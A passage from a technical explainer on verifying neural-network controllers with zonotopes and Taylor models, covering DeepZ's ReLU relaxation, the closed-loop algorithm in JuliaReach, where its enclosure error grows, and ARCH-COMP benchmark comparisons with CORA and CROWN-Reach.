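x₁ + x₂ − 3 = 0.5 − 0.2a + 1.2b + 0.3r + 0.3s, between −1.5 and 2.5.

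Both neurons are unstable. The first has λ = 2.3/3.6 ≈ 0.639 and μ ≈ 0.415, and the second has λ = 2.5/4 = 0.625 and μ ≈ 0.469. With new symbols e₁ and e₂, the outputs are approximately

h₁ = 0.735 − 0.511a − 0.256b + 0.192r − 0.192s + 0.415e₁

h₂ = 0.781 − 0.125a + 0.750b + 0.188r + 0.188s + 0.469e₂.

The table compares this zonotope with intervals that start from the same ranges for x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 3. The true ranges are those over the octagon.

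| Quantity | True range | Zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 2.30 | −0.83 to 2.30 | 0 to 2.30 |
| h₂ | 0 to 2.50 | −0.94 to 2.50 | 0 to 2.50 |
| h₁ − h₂ | −2.28 to 2.30 | −2.71 to 2.61 | −2.50 to 2.30 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 0 to 3.40 | −0.88 to 3.91 | 0 to 4.80 |
| x₁ − h₁ | 0.10 to 2.64 | −0.12 to 2.65 | −1.50 to 3.20 |

For h₁ − h₂, the zonotope gives a wider range than the intervals. Its upper bound of 2.61 occurs at a = b = s = −1 and r = 1, where x₁ − x₂ is 2.3 and x₁ + x₂ − 3 is −0.5. The true value of h₂ there is zero, but the strip extends down to −0.31, which raises the upper bound on h₁ − h₂. The zonotope also covers a larger area in the plane of h₁ and h₂, about 8.9 compared with 5.75 for the rectangle.

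For h₁ + h₂, the zonotope gives a better upper bound than intervals, which add the maxima 2.3 and 2.5 even though the first requires b = −1 and the second b = 1. The gain is much larger in the last row, for x₁ − h₁, which equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The zonotope gives the range of this difference almost exactly because x₁ and h₁ contain nearly the same multiple of a. Intervals treat x₁ and h₁ as unrelated, so they give a range almost twice as wide as the true one.

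The comparison also gives intervals an advantage, because their input ranges came from the zonotope. An analysis that used boxes from the start would have only the bounds 0.8 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.2 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2.9. Both neurons would then have outputs from 0 to 3.1, and h₁ − h₂ would range from −3.1 to 3.1.

Combinations like x₁ − h₁ matter for control because a plant's next state depends on both its current state and the control input. DeepZ's output zonotope still contains the state's symbols, so it preserves the relation between state and control input. This relation is lost only when the zonotope is converted back to a Taylor model.

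### How the error grows

The error of a single ReLU neuron depends on the width of its input range and on where the kink lies in it. If the range has midpoint m and half-width w, the formula for μ becomes

μ = (w² − m²)/(4w)

as long as w is greater than |m|, and zero otherwise. In the example, the input of h₁ has m = 0.5 and w = 1.8. Shrinking all the generators to half their length lowers μ from 0.415 to 0.156. At a quarter of their length, the range is 0.05 to 0.95, so the neuron is stable and the error disappears.

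This is why splitting the initial set helps. Many neurons become stable on each smaller piece, and the others have narrower ranges. However, on some pieces a neuron may still have the kink at the midpoint of its range, where μ is w/4, so halving the range only halves the error. Smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh do better, because their error falls at least with the square of the width when the range is narrow.

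Errors from different neurons add up. If the next layer multiplies the outputs by weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the errors widen the range of the result on each side by

|w₁|μ₁ + |w₂|μ₂ + …

This sum allows all the errors to take their worst values at once, but a single state determines all of them and rarely puts many neurons at their worst points together. DeepZ loses this relation because it gives each error its own symbol, and the loss matters more when many neurons are unstable. Schilling and colleagues found the zonotope approximation "suboptimal" for the unicycle's 500-neuron controller and split the initial set to compensate.

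The surplus from one layer also widens the ranges that the next layer starts from. If a second layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), μ would be 0.572 with the true range of h₁ − h₂, but it is 0.665 with the zonotope's range, or 16% more. The effect is worse for a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 0.5). Its input is never below 0.5, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. But the zonotope's lower bound for this input is −0.38, so DeepZ treats the neuron as unstable and adds an error with μ = 0.176. Interval bounds would have shown that the neuron is stable.

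Later weights and slopes multiply the errors from earlier layers, which can shrink or enlarge them. The size of the errors depends on the trained network as much as on the number of layers.

Singh and colleagues measured how DeepZ performs as the input set widens. They took the first 100 test images of handwritten digits and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε. The network had 34,688 hidden neurons and was trained with a method designed to make it easier to verify.

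| ε | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |

The success rate can fall because the enclosure is loose or because larger changes make the network actually misclassify some images. The time rises because more neurons become unstable as ε grows, and each of them adds a symbol to the computation.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the approximation error for the TORA oscillator's ReLU controller as "hard to tame" for JuliaReach, which splits the initial set into 240 boxes. JuliaReach needs no splitting for two other TORA controllers, one with sigmoid activations and one that combines ReLU and tanh. This difference cannot be attributed to the kink in ReLU, because the ReLU controller also has 300 hidden neurons instead of 60, starts from a box several times wider and runs for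 twice as many control cycles.

### How the number of generators grows

DeepZ never removes a generator. It adds one for each unstable ReLU neuron, that is, each neuron whose input can be either negative or positive. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the same count for the standard method. A sigmoid or tanh neuron adds a generator unless its input is a single value. The running time therefore increases with the width of the input set for ReLU networks, but hardly depends on it for sigmoid and tanh networks.

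A new generator is initially parallel to an axis because its symbol occurs in only one neuron. Right after an activation layer, the zonotope is therefore the sum of a transformed zonotope and an axis-aligned box. The next weight matrix tilts the sides of this box, and each new symbol then appears in every neuron that uses the output of its original neuron. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) makes the box a separate part of its set representation, which resembles the structured zonotope, and adapts DeepZ's ReLU step to this representation.

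For TORA, a structured zonotope with eight generators enters the network, and the output zonotope can have up to 308. The controller has only one output, so this zonotope is an interval. The unicycle's hidden layer can add as many as 500 generators to a two-dimensional zonotope, and order reduction then has to replace nearly all of them with a box.

For controllers of this size, passing the zonotope through the network takes little computation, and precision is a more serious limit. Enclosing one activation takes time proportional to the number of symbols. In the third hidden layer of TORA's controller, multiplying the 100 × 100 weight matrix by at most 208 generators takes about two million multiplications. Singh and colleagues analysed an image network with 88,500 hidden neurons in 133 seconds on average. JuliaReach computes the complete flowpipe for the cruise control, including 50 passes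 through a network with five layers of 20 neurons, in about 0.4 seconds, whether the network uses ReLU or tanh.

### What could replace DeepZ

The closed-loop algorithm only requires the network analysis to accept a zonotope and return a zonotope that encloses all possible outputs. The plant analysis does not depend on how the network analysis computes that zonotope. The software also separates the two analyses. According to the package documentation hosted by JuliaHub, the function that solves a control problem takes the plant algorithm and the controller algorithm as separate arguments, and the controller does not have to be a neural network.

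The network algorithms come from a companion package, JuliaReach's *NeuralNetworkReachability.jl* (2026). According to JuliaReach's *ForwardAlgorithms*, the package's manual page on propagating sets from input to output, the main choices besides general-purpose set operations are:

| Algorithm | Method | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | one strip per neuron | ReLU, sigmoid and tanh |
| BoxForward | a box after each activation layer | none stated |
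| AI2 | intervals, zonotopes or polytopes | ReLU only |
| SplitForward | splits the set, runs another algorithm on each piece and merges the results | those of the other algorithm |
| PolyZonoForward | polynomial approximation with polynomial zonotopes | none stated |
| Verisig | analyses the network as a dynamical system | sigmoid and tanh, one hidden layer, known to be unsound in some cases |

Verisig is unsuitable for a proof in its present form because it is unsound and may miss reachable states. The zonotope version of AI2, a predecessor of DeepZ, handles ReLU with a general operation that joins two zonotopes. In tests by Singh and colleagues, AI2 was slower and much less precise than DeepZ. PolyZonoForward can represent curved relations between input and output, but its result would have to be enclosed in a zonotope before the existing conversion could use it.

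SplitForward is the most direct remedy for unstable neurons. It splits the set only for the network pass, which avoids the separate plant analysis that each piece needs when the user splits the initial set. However, the merged result must cover all the pieces, which undoes part of the gain.

The algorithm could also use methods from outside the package. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, show that a hybrid zonotope can describe the input-output relation of a ReLU network exactly. Hybrid zonotopes have additional symbols that take only the values −1 and 1, which lets them represent the two sides of each ReLU's kink. The library auto_LiRPA computes linear upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs, including the CROWN bounds that another tool combines directly with Taylor models. The present algorithm would first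 have to enclose either result in an ordinary zonotope, so the hybrid zonotope's description of the network would no longer be exact.

Schilling and colleagues suggest running several network analyses and choosing or combining their results. This would be simple for controllers with a single output, because every method then returns an interval, and the intersection of two sound intervals is sound. If h₁ − h₂ were the control input, DeepZ would give −2.71 to 2.61, BoxForward could give −2.50 to 2.30, and the algorithm could keep the narrower interval. Keeping only an interval would lose nothing, since the algorithm discards the relation between control input and state anyway. The package's manual lists no algorithm that combines results this way, and JuliaReach's entry in the 2026 competition still used the zonotope analysis of Singh and colleagues.

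## What happens over a full control cycle, and where does the error grow?

Algorithm 1 of Schilling and colleagues combines the two conversions and the network analysis in a loop that runs once per control cycle. The loop calls the algorithm ρ_N to analyze the network (DeepZ in JuliaReach) and the algorithm ρ_f to analyze the plant. ρ_f takes a Taylor model and returns a flowpipe.

A cart on a straight track makes the steps concrete. Its position p and velocity v obey

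p′ = v, v′ = u.

The cart's position p and velocity v both start between −1 and 1. A control cycle lasts one time unit, and the network computes u = −0.5p − v. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume all neurons are stable on the states considered, so DeepZ adds no error. In the long run, this controller halves the cart's deviation from the origin every cycle.

### One cycle, line by line

Line 1 turns the initial set into a Taylor model Tx. For the cart, Tx is p = a and v = b, with one symbol per state variable. A box or a structured zonotope converts exactly, but any other shape must first be enclosed in one of these.

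Line 2 starts the loop, and line 3 converts a copy of Tx to a structured zonotope and applies the map p2c. If p2c is not affine, the tool can instead apply it to the Taylor model before the conversion. The conversion loses precision, but this affects only the network's input because Tx is unchanged and the plant analysis continues from the original polynomials.

Line 4 sends the zonotope through ρ_N and applies c2p. The cart's control input is then u = −0.5a − b, which still contains the state's symbols a and b.

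Line 5 reduces this zonotope to the structured form and converts it to a Taylor model Tu. The cart has a single control input, so the reduced zonotope is the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. The Taylor model is then u = 1.5s, where s is a new symbol.

Line 6 merges Tx and Tu into one Taylor model of n + m variables, treating each control input as an extra state variable that stays constant during the cycle. The script in JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)* gives an example. The oscillator has four state variables, and the function for its differential equations adds a fifth, whose derivative is zero. The script initially sets this variable to zero as a placeholder for the controller's first output.

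Line 7 runs ρ_f for one control cycle. It returns what Schilling and colleagues call a Taylor-model reach set, which is a Taylor model in time whose coefficients are themselves polynomials in the symbols. The cart's motion is simple enough for an exact formula:

p(t) = a + bt + 0.75st²

v(t) = b + 1.5st.

These two lines cover every time between 0 and 1. A nonlinear plant usually needs several time steps per cycle, each with its own polynomials and remainder.

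Line 8 evaluates the formulas at the next sampling time, and line 9 drops the control input. (The published pseudocode evaluates them at kτ. Since k starts at 0, the next sampling time is (k+1)τ.) The new Tx is

p = a + b + 0.75s

v = b + 1.5s,

and the loop returns to line 3. After the last cycle, line 11 returns the reach sets of all cycles. If the time horizon is not a multiple of the control period, the algorithm runs the loop body once more for the remaining time.

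The tool then compares the reach sets with the requirement. The TORA script encloses them in boxes for this comparison. This also reduces precision, but the loss cannot accumulate because later cycles do not use the boxes.

### Why the result is an enclosure

The proof uses induction over the cycles to show that, at the start of cycle k, Tx contains the state x(kτ) of every trajectory that begins in the initial set. Line 1 makes this true for k = 0.

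Suppose the claim holds for some k, and take any one of these trajectories. Its state x(kτ) lies in Tx, so the zonotope from line 3 contains the corresponding network input. Because ρ_N is sound, the zonotope from line 4 contains the control input uₖ that the network computes, and line 5 can only enlarge that zonotope. If Tx and Tu share no symbols, the merged model from line 6 contains every state in Tx together with every input in Tu, including the pair (x(kτ), uₖ). Since ρ_f is also sound, line 7 then covers the trajectory during the whole cycle, and lines 8 and 9 leave a Taylor model that contains x((k+1)τ), which proves the claim for k + 1.

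The proof never uses the fact that the network computed uₖ from this particular x(kτ). Line 6 admits all combinations of state and input, although only those with u = N(x) can occur. This makes the proof short, but most of the precision can be lost at this step.

### Which relations survive the cycle

Line 6 leaves Tx unchanged, which preserves the relations among the state variables. The table shows the benefit of keeping these relations for the cart after one cycle. Each entry is the half-width of a range centred on zero.

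| Set after one cycle | p | v | p − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm 1, with u = 1.5s | 2.75 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| The same, with u as a remainder of ±1.5 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| Upright box around the computed set | 2.75 | 2.50 | 5.25 |

The computed range of v is five times too wide, but the range of p − v is exact. At the end of the cycle, p − v equals a − 0.5u, which is largest when a is 1 and u is −1.5. The real controller outputs −1.5 when a and b are both 1, so the algorithm's worst case for p − v really occurs. An algorithm that passed on only the ranges of p and v would make the range of p − v three times too wide.

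The two middle rows differ because of how line 5 writes the interval. If it is written as 1.5s, the shared symbol s preserves the link between the control input's effects on p and v. If it is written as a remainder, it adds ±0.75 to p and ±1.5 to v independently. The published conversion does not favour the first form, which is better. For a control set that is a box, Schilling and colleagues put the whole range into the remainder. For a zonotope with one output, Girard's score is zero for every generator, so it does not determine which generator keeps a symbol. If the term −b keeps its symbol and −0.5a goes into the remainder, the half-width of p − v is 2.25. For controllers with one output, writing the full interval with one symbol would improve the conversion without changing the set of inputs or adding symbols.

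With several control inputs, the matrix M also preserves part of the relation among them. For example, the unicycle's network computes acceleration and steering rate from the same state. If its most slanted generators increase both together, the Taylor model of the inputs preserves this relation.

The relation between state and control is lost because Tu has its own symbols, one per control input. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, reach the same conclusion about an interface that uses zonotopes with n × 2n generator matrices, the same size as [M D]. This interface keeps first-order dependencies when sets pass between plant and network, but it loses the dependencies between the network's input and output.

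#### The symbols of earlier control inputs

After one cycle, the cart's state contains three symbols: a, b and s. The next control input needs its own symbol, for a total of four, but a merged Taylor model for two state variables and one input has only three. Schilling and colleagues write that the merge works because Tx does not depend on the inputs. This is true of the new inputs, which cannot affect the state before the cycle begins. But the state depends on the previous inputs, and Schilling and colleagues do not explain what happens to their symbols.

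Reusing s for the new input would be unsound. Suppose that a state variable is x = 0.5s and that the network computes u = −x. The range of u is −0.5 to 0.5, which line 5 would write as 0.5s. The merged model would then contain only pairs with u = x, so it would miss real pairs such as x = 0.5, u = −0.5.

There are several sound ways to free the symbol:

- The algorithm can move the terms with s into the remainder. For the cart, this widens p − v from 1.75 to 3.25, because the link that s provided between p and v disappears.
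- It can enclose the whole state in a structured zonotope and continue with new symbols. This loses nothing for the cart, whose zonotope has the generators (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.75, 1.5), because the one that has to go into D already lies along an axis. For a nonlinear plant, however, it would flatten the curved terms that the algorithm is meant to preserve.
- It can add symbols in every cycle. The unicycle would have 104 of them after 50 cycles, which is affordable if the polynomials are linear and hopeless if they have degree 10.

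The *ClosedLoopReachability.jl* package cites the paper as its reference. Its documentation on JuliaHub lists `TaylorModelReconstructor` as the default component at the interface but does not describe how it assigns symbols. The assignment affects precision because it determines how long the analysis preserves relations among state variables that arise from a common control input.

### What it costs to forget u = N(x)

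The plant x′ = u isolates this loss. Suppose a control cycle lasts one time unit, the network computes u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. One cycle takes x to x + u = 0.5x, so the true half-width after k cycles is 0.5ᵏ.

Algorithm 1 begins with x = a. The network analysis returns u = −0.5a, which line 5 turns into the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, or 0.5b with a new symbol b. At the end of the cycle the state is a + 0.5b, with a half-width of 1.5. The next cycle multiplies the half-width by 1.5 again:

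| Cycles | True half-width | Computed half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 57.7 |

These growth rates are the same as in the introductory example, even though the two tools now exchange their complete set descriptions instead of only ranges. The entire surplus comes from line 6, because every other step is exact in this example. The polynomial is linear, the network analysis adds no error, order reduction changes nothing in one dimension, and the plant analysis needs no remainder.

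The error from ignoring the relation between state and control input depends on the plant and the controller. For a linear plant with one state variable, let α be the factor by which the plant multiplies a deviation during one cycle when the control input is zero. Let β be the distance that one unit of control moves the state, and κ the size of the network's response to one unit of deviation. If the controller pushes against the deviation, the true half-width changes by the factor |α − βκ| per cycle, and the computed one by α + βκ. If the controller pushed in the same direction as the deviation, both factors would be α + βκ, and ignoring the relation would add no error. The added error is therefore specific to controllers that stabilise the plant, as most are designed to do.

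Despite this error, the enclosure can still shrink if the plant is stable without control. For x′ = −x + u and a cycle of one time unit, α is only 0.37. With u = −0.5x, the true factor per cycle is 0.05 and the computed one is 0.68. After ten cycles the enclosure is far too wide, but it is only about 0.02 times its initial width.

For an unstable plant, by contrast, α is greater than 1, so the computed set grows in every cycle however well the controller works. A better network analysis cannot prevent this, because even the exact range of u can only widen the state set when u and the state are treated as independent.

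Reading the sensors more often does not help either, because each cycle adds less width but there are more cycles. For x′ = u with u = −0.5x over ten time units, the computed half-width is 57.7 with ten cycles and 131.5 with a hundred, and it approaches e⁵, about 148, as the cycles get shorter.

A proof can still succeed if the enclosure grows, as long as the enclosure stays within the requirement's tolerance until the time horizon ends. The unicycle's heading obeys θ′ = u₂, so α is 1 and the heading's computed range can never narrow if the algorithm treats θ and u₂ as independent. The range starts 0.01 wide, and the target allows 0.12. Over 50 cycles, the range can therefore grow by an average of at most about 5% per cycle, and only if the final set is centered in the target. Small initial sets, weak feedback and short horizons all make it easier to stay within the tolerance.

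### Splitting the initial set

The usual remedy is to split the initial set and run the whole algorithm on each piece. In the example x′ = u, dividing the interval from −1 to 1 into s equal pieces gives each piece a half-width of 1/s, which grows to 1.5ᵏ/s after k cycles. The growth factor is still 1.5 because line 6 discards the same relation however small the set is.

Splitting still works because the algorithm tracks the centre of each piece correctly. The centre is a constant with no symbol attached, so there is no relation to lose. A piece centred at 0.8 is centred at 0.4 after one cycle and at 0.2 after two, as a real trajectory from 0.8 would be, and only the margin around the centre grows. As the number of pieces increases, the analysis becomes more like a large set of simulations, each with a guaranteed margin.

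The number of pieces needed grows quickly with the time horizon. To keep all pieces between −1 and 1, the example needs 58 pieces for ten cycles and 3,326 for twenty. Doubling the number of pieces adds only 1.7 cycles. Splitting is less efficient in several dimensions, since halving the range of each of four state variables produces 16 separate problems. Splitting only some of the variables is often enough. For instance, Schilling and colleagues divided the unicycle's heading into eight parts, which raises the permitted growth of its range from 5% to just under 10% per cycle.

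Splitting the set reduces the errors from the conversion and the network analysis more effectively than the error from the lost relation. The first two errors often shrink faster than the set's width, while the third shrinks only in proportion to it.

The separate runs are independent, so they can run in parallel, although the implementation that Schilling and colleagues tested in 2021 ran them one after another. The package splits only if the user asks it to, and the user has to choose where. The script in JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum* splits the range of one state variable at 1.1 and 1.16 and the range of the other at 0.09, 0.145 and 0.18. These uneven positions look like the result of trial and error.

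Trapiello and colleagues automate the decision by bisecting the initial variable that most influences the result. They can measure this influence because their method keeps symbols through the whole loop. The same measurement would be misleading under Algorithm 1. In the example x′ = u, the symbol a keeps the coefficient 1 in every cycle if the algorithm does not replace it. After ten cycles, the state in the Taylor model would still change one for one with its initial value, although the true coefficient is 0.001.

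### "Most dependencies" or only ranges?

Published descriptions of the method disagree about how well it preserves dependencies between control cycles. Schilling and colleagues conclude that their approach preserves "most dependencies". In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sort seven combinations of tools into two groups. They place JuliaReach, NNV, CORA and others in the group that computes "pure range" enclosures, and only Verisig 2.0 and their own tool, POLAR-Express, in the group that computes functional enclosures.

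A functional enclosure expresses the state at a later time as a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus a remainder. Substituting a particular initial state gives a narrow enclosure of the trajectory that starts there. Wang and colleagues are right if this definition is applied to the closed loop. In the example x′ = u, Algorithm 1 gives a + 0.5b after one cycle. For the initial value a = 1, this ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, but the true value is 0.5. After ten cycles, fixing the initial value narrows the computed range by less than 2%. A functional enclosure would give 0.5a after one cycle and 0.25a after two, without this spread.

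The classification hides a difference within the group, however. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues connect the network verifier α,β-CROWN to Flow\* through intervals. Algorithm 1 passes the network a zonotope instead of a box and can pass the plant a set of control inputs that still vary together. Within each cycle, Algorithm 1's plant analysis is functional in the ordinary sense, because it expresses the state as a polynomial in the state and control symbols at the start of the cycle. The cart's range for p − v shows the benefit. If the controller has only one output, though, Algorithm 1 passes the plant just an interval, as the baseline does.

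Whether Algorithm 1 preserves "most" dependencies depends on how one counts them. The unicycle has four state variables and two control inputs, and the algorithm can preserve relations within 7 of the 15 pairs of these quantities: the six pairs of state variables and the one pair of inputs. It loses the eight relations between a state variable and an input. For TORA, it can preserve six of ten. Counting pairs also ignores that some relations matter more than others. For example, the cart's enclosure is about ten times too wide in both variables after two cycles, even if the algorithm preserves every relation between p and v.

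Error can accumulate in range-based methods even when the plant is linear and the initial set is small. For example, the enclosure of the linear plant x′ = u grows by the same factor from any initial width. Wang and colleagues attribute the accumulation to nonlinear plants and large initial sets, which do make it worse.

### Where each error enters

The formula for one state variable extends to the other errors. If rₖ is the computed half-width at the start of cycle k, then

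rₖ₊₁ = αrₖ + β(κrₖ + ε) + ρ.

Here ε is the surplus that lines 3 to 5 add to the range of the control input, and ρ is the surplus from the plant analysis in line 7. The factor β limits the effect of ε in a single cycle. For example, an error of 0.1 in the unicycle's steering rate moves the heading by only 0.02 before the next reading.

In later cycles, however, both kinds of surplus grow by the factor α + βκ, like the rest of the set, because the relation between state and control is lost. Suppose that the other steps in the example x′ = u added 0.001 to the half-width in every cycle. After ten cycles these additions would amount to 0.113. In a method that kept the relation for the error terms too, they would amount to 0.002, because the controller would counteract them like any other deviation.

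| Source of error | Line | What it widens | As the set's width w shrinks | Absent when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a zonotope | 3 | the network's input | falls with w² or faster | the Taylor model is linear |
| Network relaxation | 4 | the control range | falls with w at a kink, with w² for smooth activations | all neurons are stable |
| Order reduction | 5 | combinations of control inputs | falls with w | the controller has one output |
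| Forgotten relation | 6 | the state after the cycle | falls with w | the control input is constant over the set |
| Plant remainder | 7 | the state after the cycle | partly independent of w | the polynomials describe the motion exactly |

Part of the plant remainder does not depend on the width, because the tool also truncates the expansion in time, which causes an error even for a single initial state. Shorter time steps or a higher order reduce this error. JuliaIntervals' *TaylorModels.jl*, the library behind the plant analysis, validates each step with epsilon inflation, which widens a candidate remainder slightly until it passes the fixed-point test.

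The library also has two functions that move a remainder into the polynomial, where later steps can track it more precisely. With one variable a in [−1, 1], a + [−0.1, 0.1] could become 1.1a. The range is the same, but a = 1 no longer represents the trajectory that started at 1. This is harmless if only the set of states matters, but the result is no longer a functional enclosure.

The user can shift error between lines 3 and 7. Sasaki and colleagues explain that the plant algorithm has one parameter for the order of the expansion in time and another, `orderQ`, for the order in space, meaning in the symbols. The scripts for TORA and the inverted pendulum both set `orderQ` to 1, so their Taylor models are linear in the symbols and convert to zonotopes without loss, but all curvature ends up in the plant remainder. A higher order would keep the curvature in Tx from cycle to cycle, and line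 3 would have to enclose it in a box only for the network. However, the polynomials would be larger in every time step.

For TORA's ReLU controller, the conversion is exact because `orderQ` is 1, and order reduction is exact because the controller has one output. The plant's only nonlinear term is 0.1 sin(x₃), which a straight line approximates to within 0.00005 over the initial range of x₃. The script also sets a tolerance of 0.03 for the plant analysis, compared with 10⁻⁹ for the pendulum, which suggests that the plant remainder is not the main source of error. Of the sources in the table, this leaves the network relaxation and the forgotten relation as the likely main ones. No published experiment measures their effects separately.

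These errors need different remedies. Schilling and colleagues point out that their algorithm can benefit from future advances in plant and network analysis, which is true of lines 4 and 7. A tighter enclosure of ReLU would reduce ε. It would not reduce the error from line 6, because in the example x′ = u the network analysis is already exact and the enclosure still grows by half in every cycle. Removing that growth requires control inputs that keep the symbols of the state, as in CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bounds on the network symbolically with the plant's Taylor models, or in the framework by Shen and Chou (2026).

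## How well does the method work on shared benchmarks?

Whether an enclosure is tight enough depends on both the errors and the requirement, so only tests on concrete systems can show how useful the method is. Most of the evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition where developers run their verification tools on common benchmarks. Its category for neural-network control systems had seven benchmarks in 2021 and has used the same 12 since 2024. On each benchmark, a tool can prove the requirement, refute it with a trajectory that violates it, or return "unknown".

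### The first evaluation

Schilling and colleagues presented their algorithm at the AAAI conference in 2022 and tested it on six of the seven benchmarks from 2021. The seventh, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, runs in discrete time and uses several networks. They ran JuliaReach on a laptop with a 2.2 GHz quad-core processor and compared it with Sherlock, which replaces the network with a polynomial and so never switches between kinds of set.

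Schilling and colleagues studied the unicycle most closely. The initial set has 32 corners when the disturbance is counted as a fifth dimension. Simulations from these corners and from random points enter the target only at the last moment, so the final enclosure has to be tight. A single run narrowly missed the target, so they split the range of x into three parts and the range of the heading into eight, giving 24 boxes. With Taylor models of order 10 and an error tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, JuliaReach proved the requirement in 93 seconds, or about four seconds per box. The enclosures from different boxes soon overlapped, because the controller quickly steers different starting states towards the same path.

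Sherlock proved the same requirement without splitting, but took 526 seconds. It must repeat its analysis for every output of the network, so controllers with several outputs are slow to verify.

| System | States | Hidden neurons | Control inputs | Cycles | Sherlock | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 2 | 50 | 526 s | 93 s |
| TORA | 4 | 300 | 1 | 20 | 30 s | 2,040 s |
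| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 4 s | 1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 1 | 20 | 1 s | 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 50 | 2 | 20 | diverged after 6 s | 4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 6 | 20 | diverged after 169 s | 29 s |

JuliaReach's weak case was TORA, where it took 68 times as long as Sherlock. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to the zonotope analysis of the network, which was so coarse that they had to split heavily. Part of the gap may also come from JuliaReach losing the relation between state and control input, which Sherlock's polynomial keeps.

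JuliaReach completed all 20 control cycles on the double pendulum and the airplane, while Sherlock's enclosures diverged on both. On the pendulum, Sherlock stopped after the first cycle. Even when it started from pieces of the initial set that were 30,000 times narrower in every state variable, it lasted only seven cycles. On the airplane, it lasted ten.

These two successes are weaker evidence than they look. Sherlock only accepts networks with a ReLU at the output, so Schilling and colleagues changed the controllers of the last four systems in the table. The changed controllers no longer meet the original requirements, and the comparison covers only running time and tightness. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so a changed controller can push in only one direction. JuliaReach's algorithm loses the most precision when the controller counteracts deviations, so the changed systems may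 be easier for it than the original ones. The airplane's trajectories spread so quickly that Schilling and colleagues had to choose a smaller initial set.

With the original controllers, JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every benchmark of the 2021 competition. Some of these benchmarks cannot be verified because their requirements are false. In the 2026 results, for instance, JuliaReach refutes the requirement for the airplane.

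### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues compare four tools on the current 12 benchmarks. Among them, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. All tools ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Each team chose its own settings for each benchmark, including whether and how to split the initial set.

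Five benchmarks are newer than the first evaluation:

- Attitude control: a rotating rigid body with six state variables must avoid a set of states for 30 cycles.
- Quadrotor: a drone with 12 state variables must climb to a given altitude within 50 cycles.
- Docking: a spacecraft must respect a speed limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft, for 40 cycles.
- Navigation: a robot must get around an obstacle and reach a goal after 30 cycles. There are two controllers of the same size, a standard one and a robust one.
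- Cart-pole: a cart must balance a pole, with 500 cycles in ten seconds.

The table gives times in seconds. Where Sasaki and colleagues report it, the number of boxes into which a tool split the initial set is in brackets.

| Benchmark | JuliaReach | CORA | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 0.5 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 |
| TORA, ReLU | proved, 66 (240) | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 (12) |
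| TORA, sigmoid | proved, 0.15 | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 |
| TORA, ReLU and tanh | proved, 0.12 | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 |
| Unicycle | proved, 7.1 (21) | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 (12) | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | proved, 825 (72) | unknown | proved, 67 (225) |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | refuted, 0.4 | refuted, 5.6 | refuted, 1.2 |
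| Airplane | refuted, 1.9 | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 |
| Attitude control | proved, 7.2 | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 |
| Quadrotor | unknown | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 (1,024) |
| Docking | unknown | unknown | no result |
| Navigation, standard controller | not proved | proved, 412 | proved, 135 (640) |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 7.6 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 (25) |
| Cart-pole | no result | only for a smaller initial set | unknown |

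Of these 15 problems, JuliaReach settles 11, CORA 12 and CROWN-Reach 13. The table omits the collision-avoidance benchmark because JuliaReach and CORA handled it with custom algorithms, so it does not test the method discussed here.

The two refutations do not test the method much either. To refute a requirement, JuliaReach starts from a single point and computes a guaranteed enclosure around one trajectory. With no initial uncertainty, there are hardly any relations between variables to lose. For the airplane, starting from the corner of the initial set with the highest values leads to a violation within seven cycles.

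immrax belongs in a separate comparison because it assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at sampling times. It proves the cruise-control requirement in 0.12 seconds and the two easier TORA requirements in 0.04 seconds each. For the single pendulum, however, it finds a violation where the other three tools find a proof. Both answers can be right, since they concern different systems: with continuous feedback, the pendulum reaches the required range of angles too late.

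### What the proofs cost

JuliaReach does well when the initial set is small and the network is easy to enclose. It needs about half a second for the cruise control and less than 0.2 seconds for each of the two easier TORA controllers, which take CORA and CROWN-Reach several seconds. On other benchmarks, it often depends on splitting the initial set into boxes. The next table lists the settings from Sasaki and colleagues. `orderT` is the order of the expansion in time, and the last column gives the total time divided by the number of boxes.

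| Benchmark | Tolerance | `orderT` | Boxes | Seconds per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
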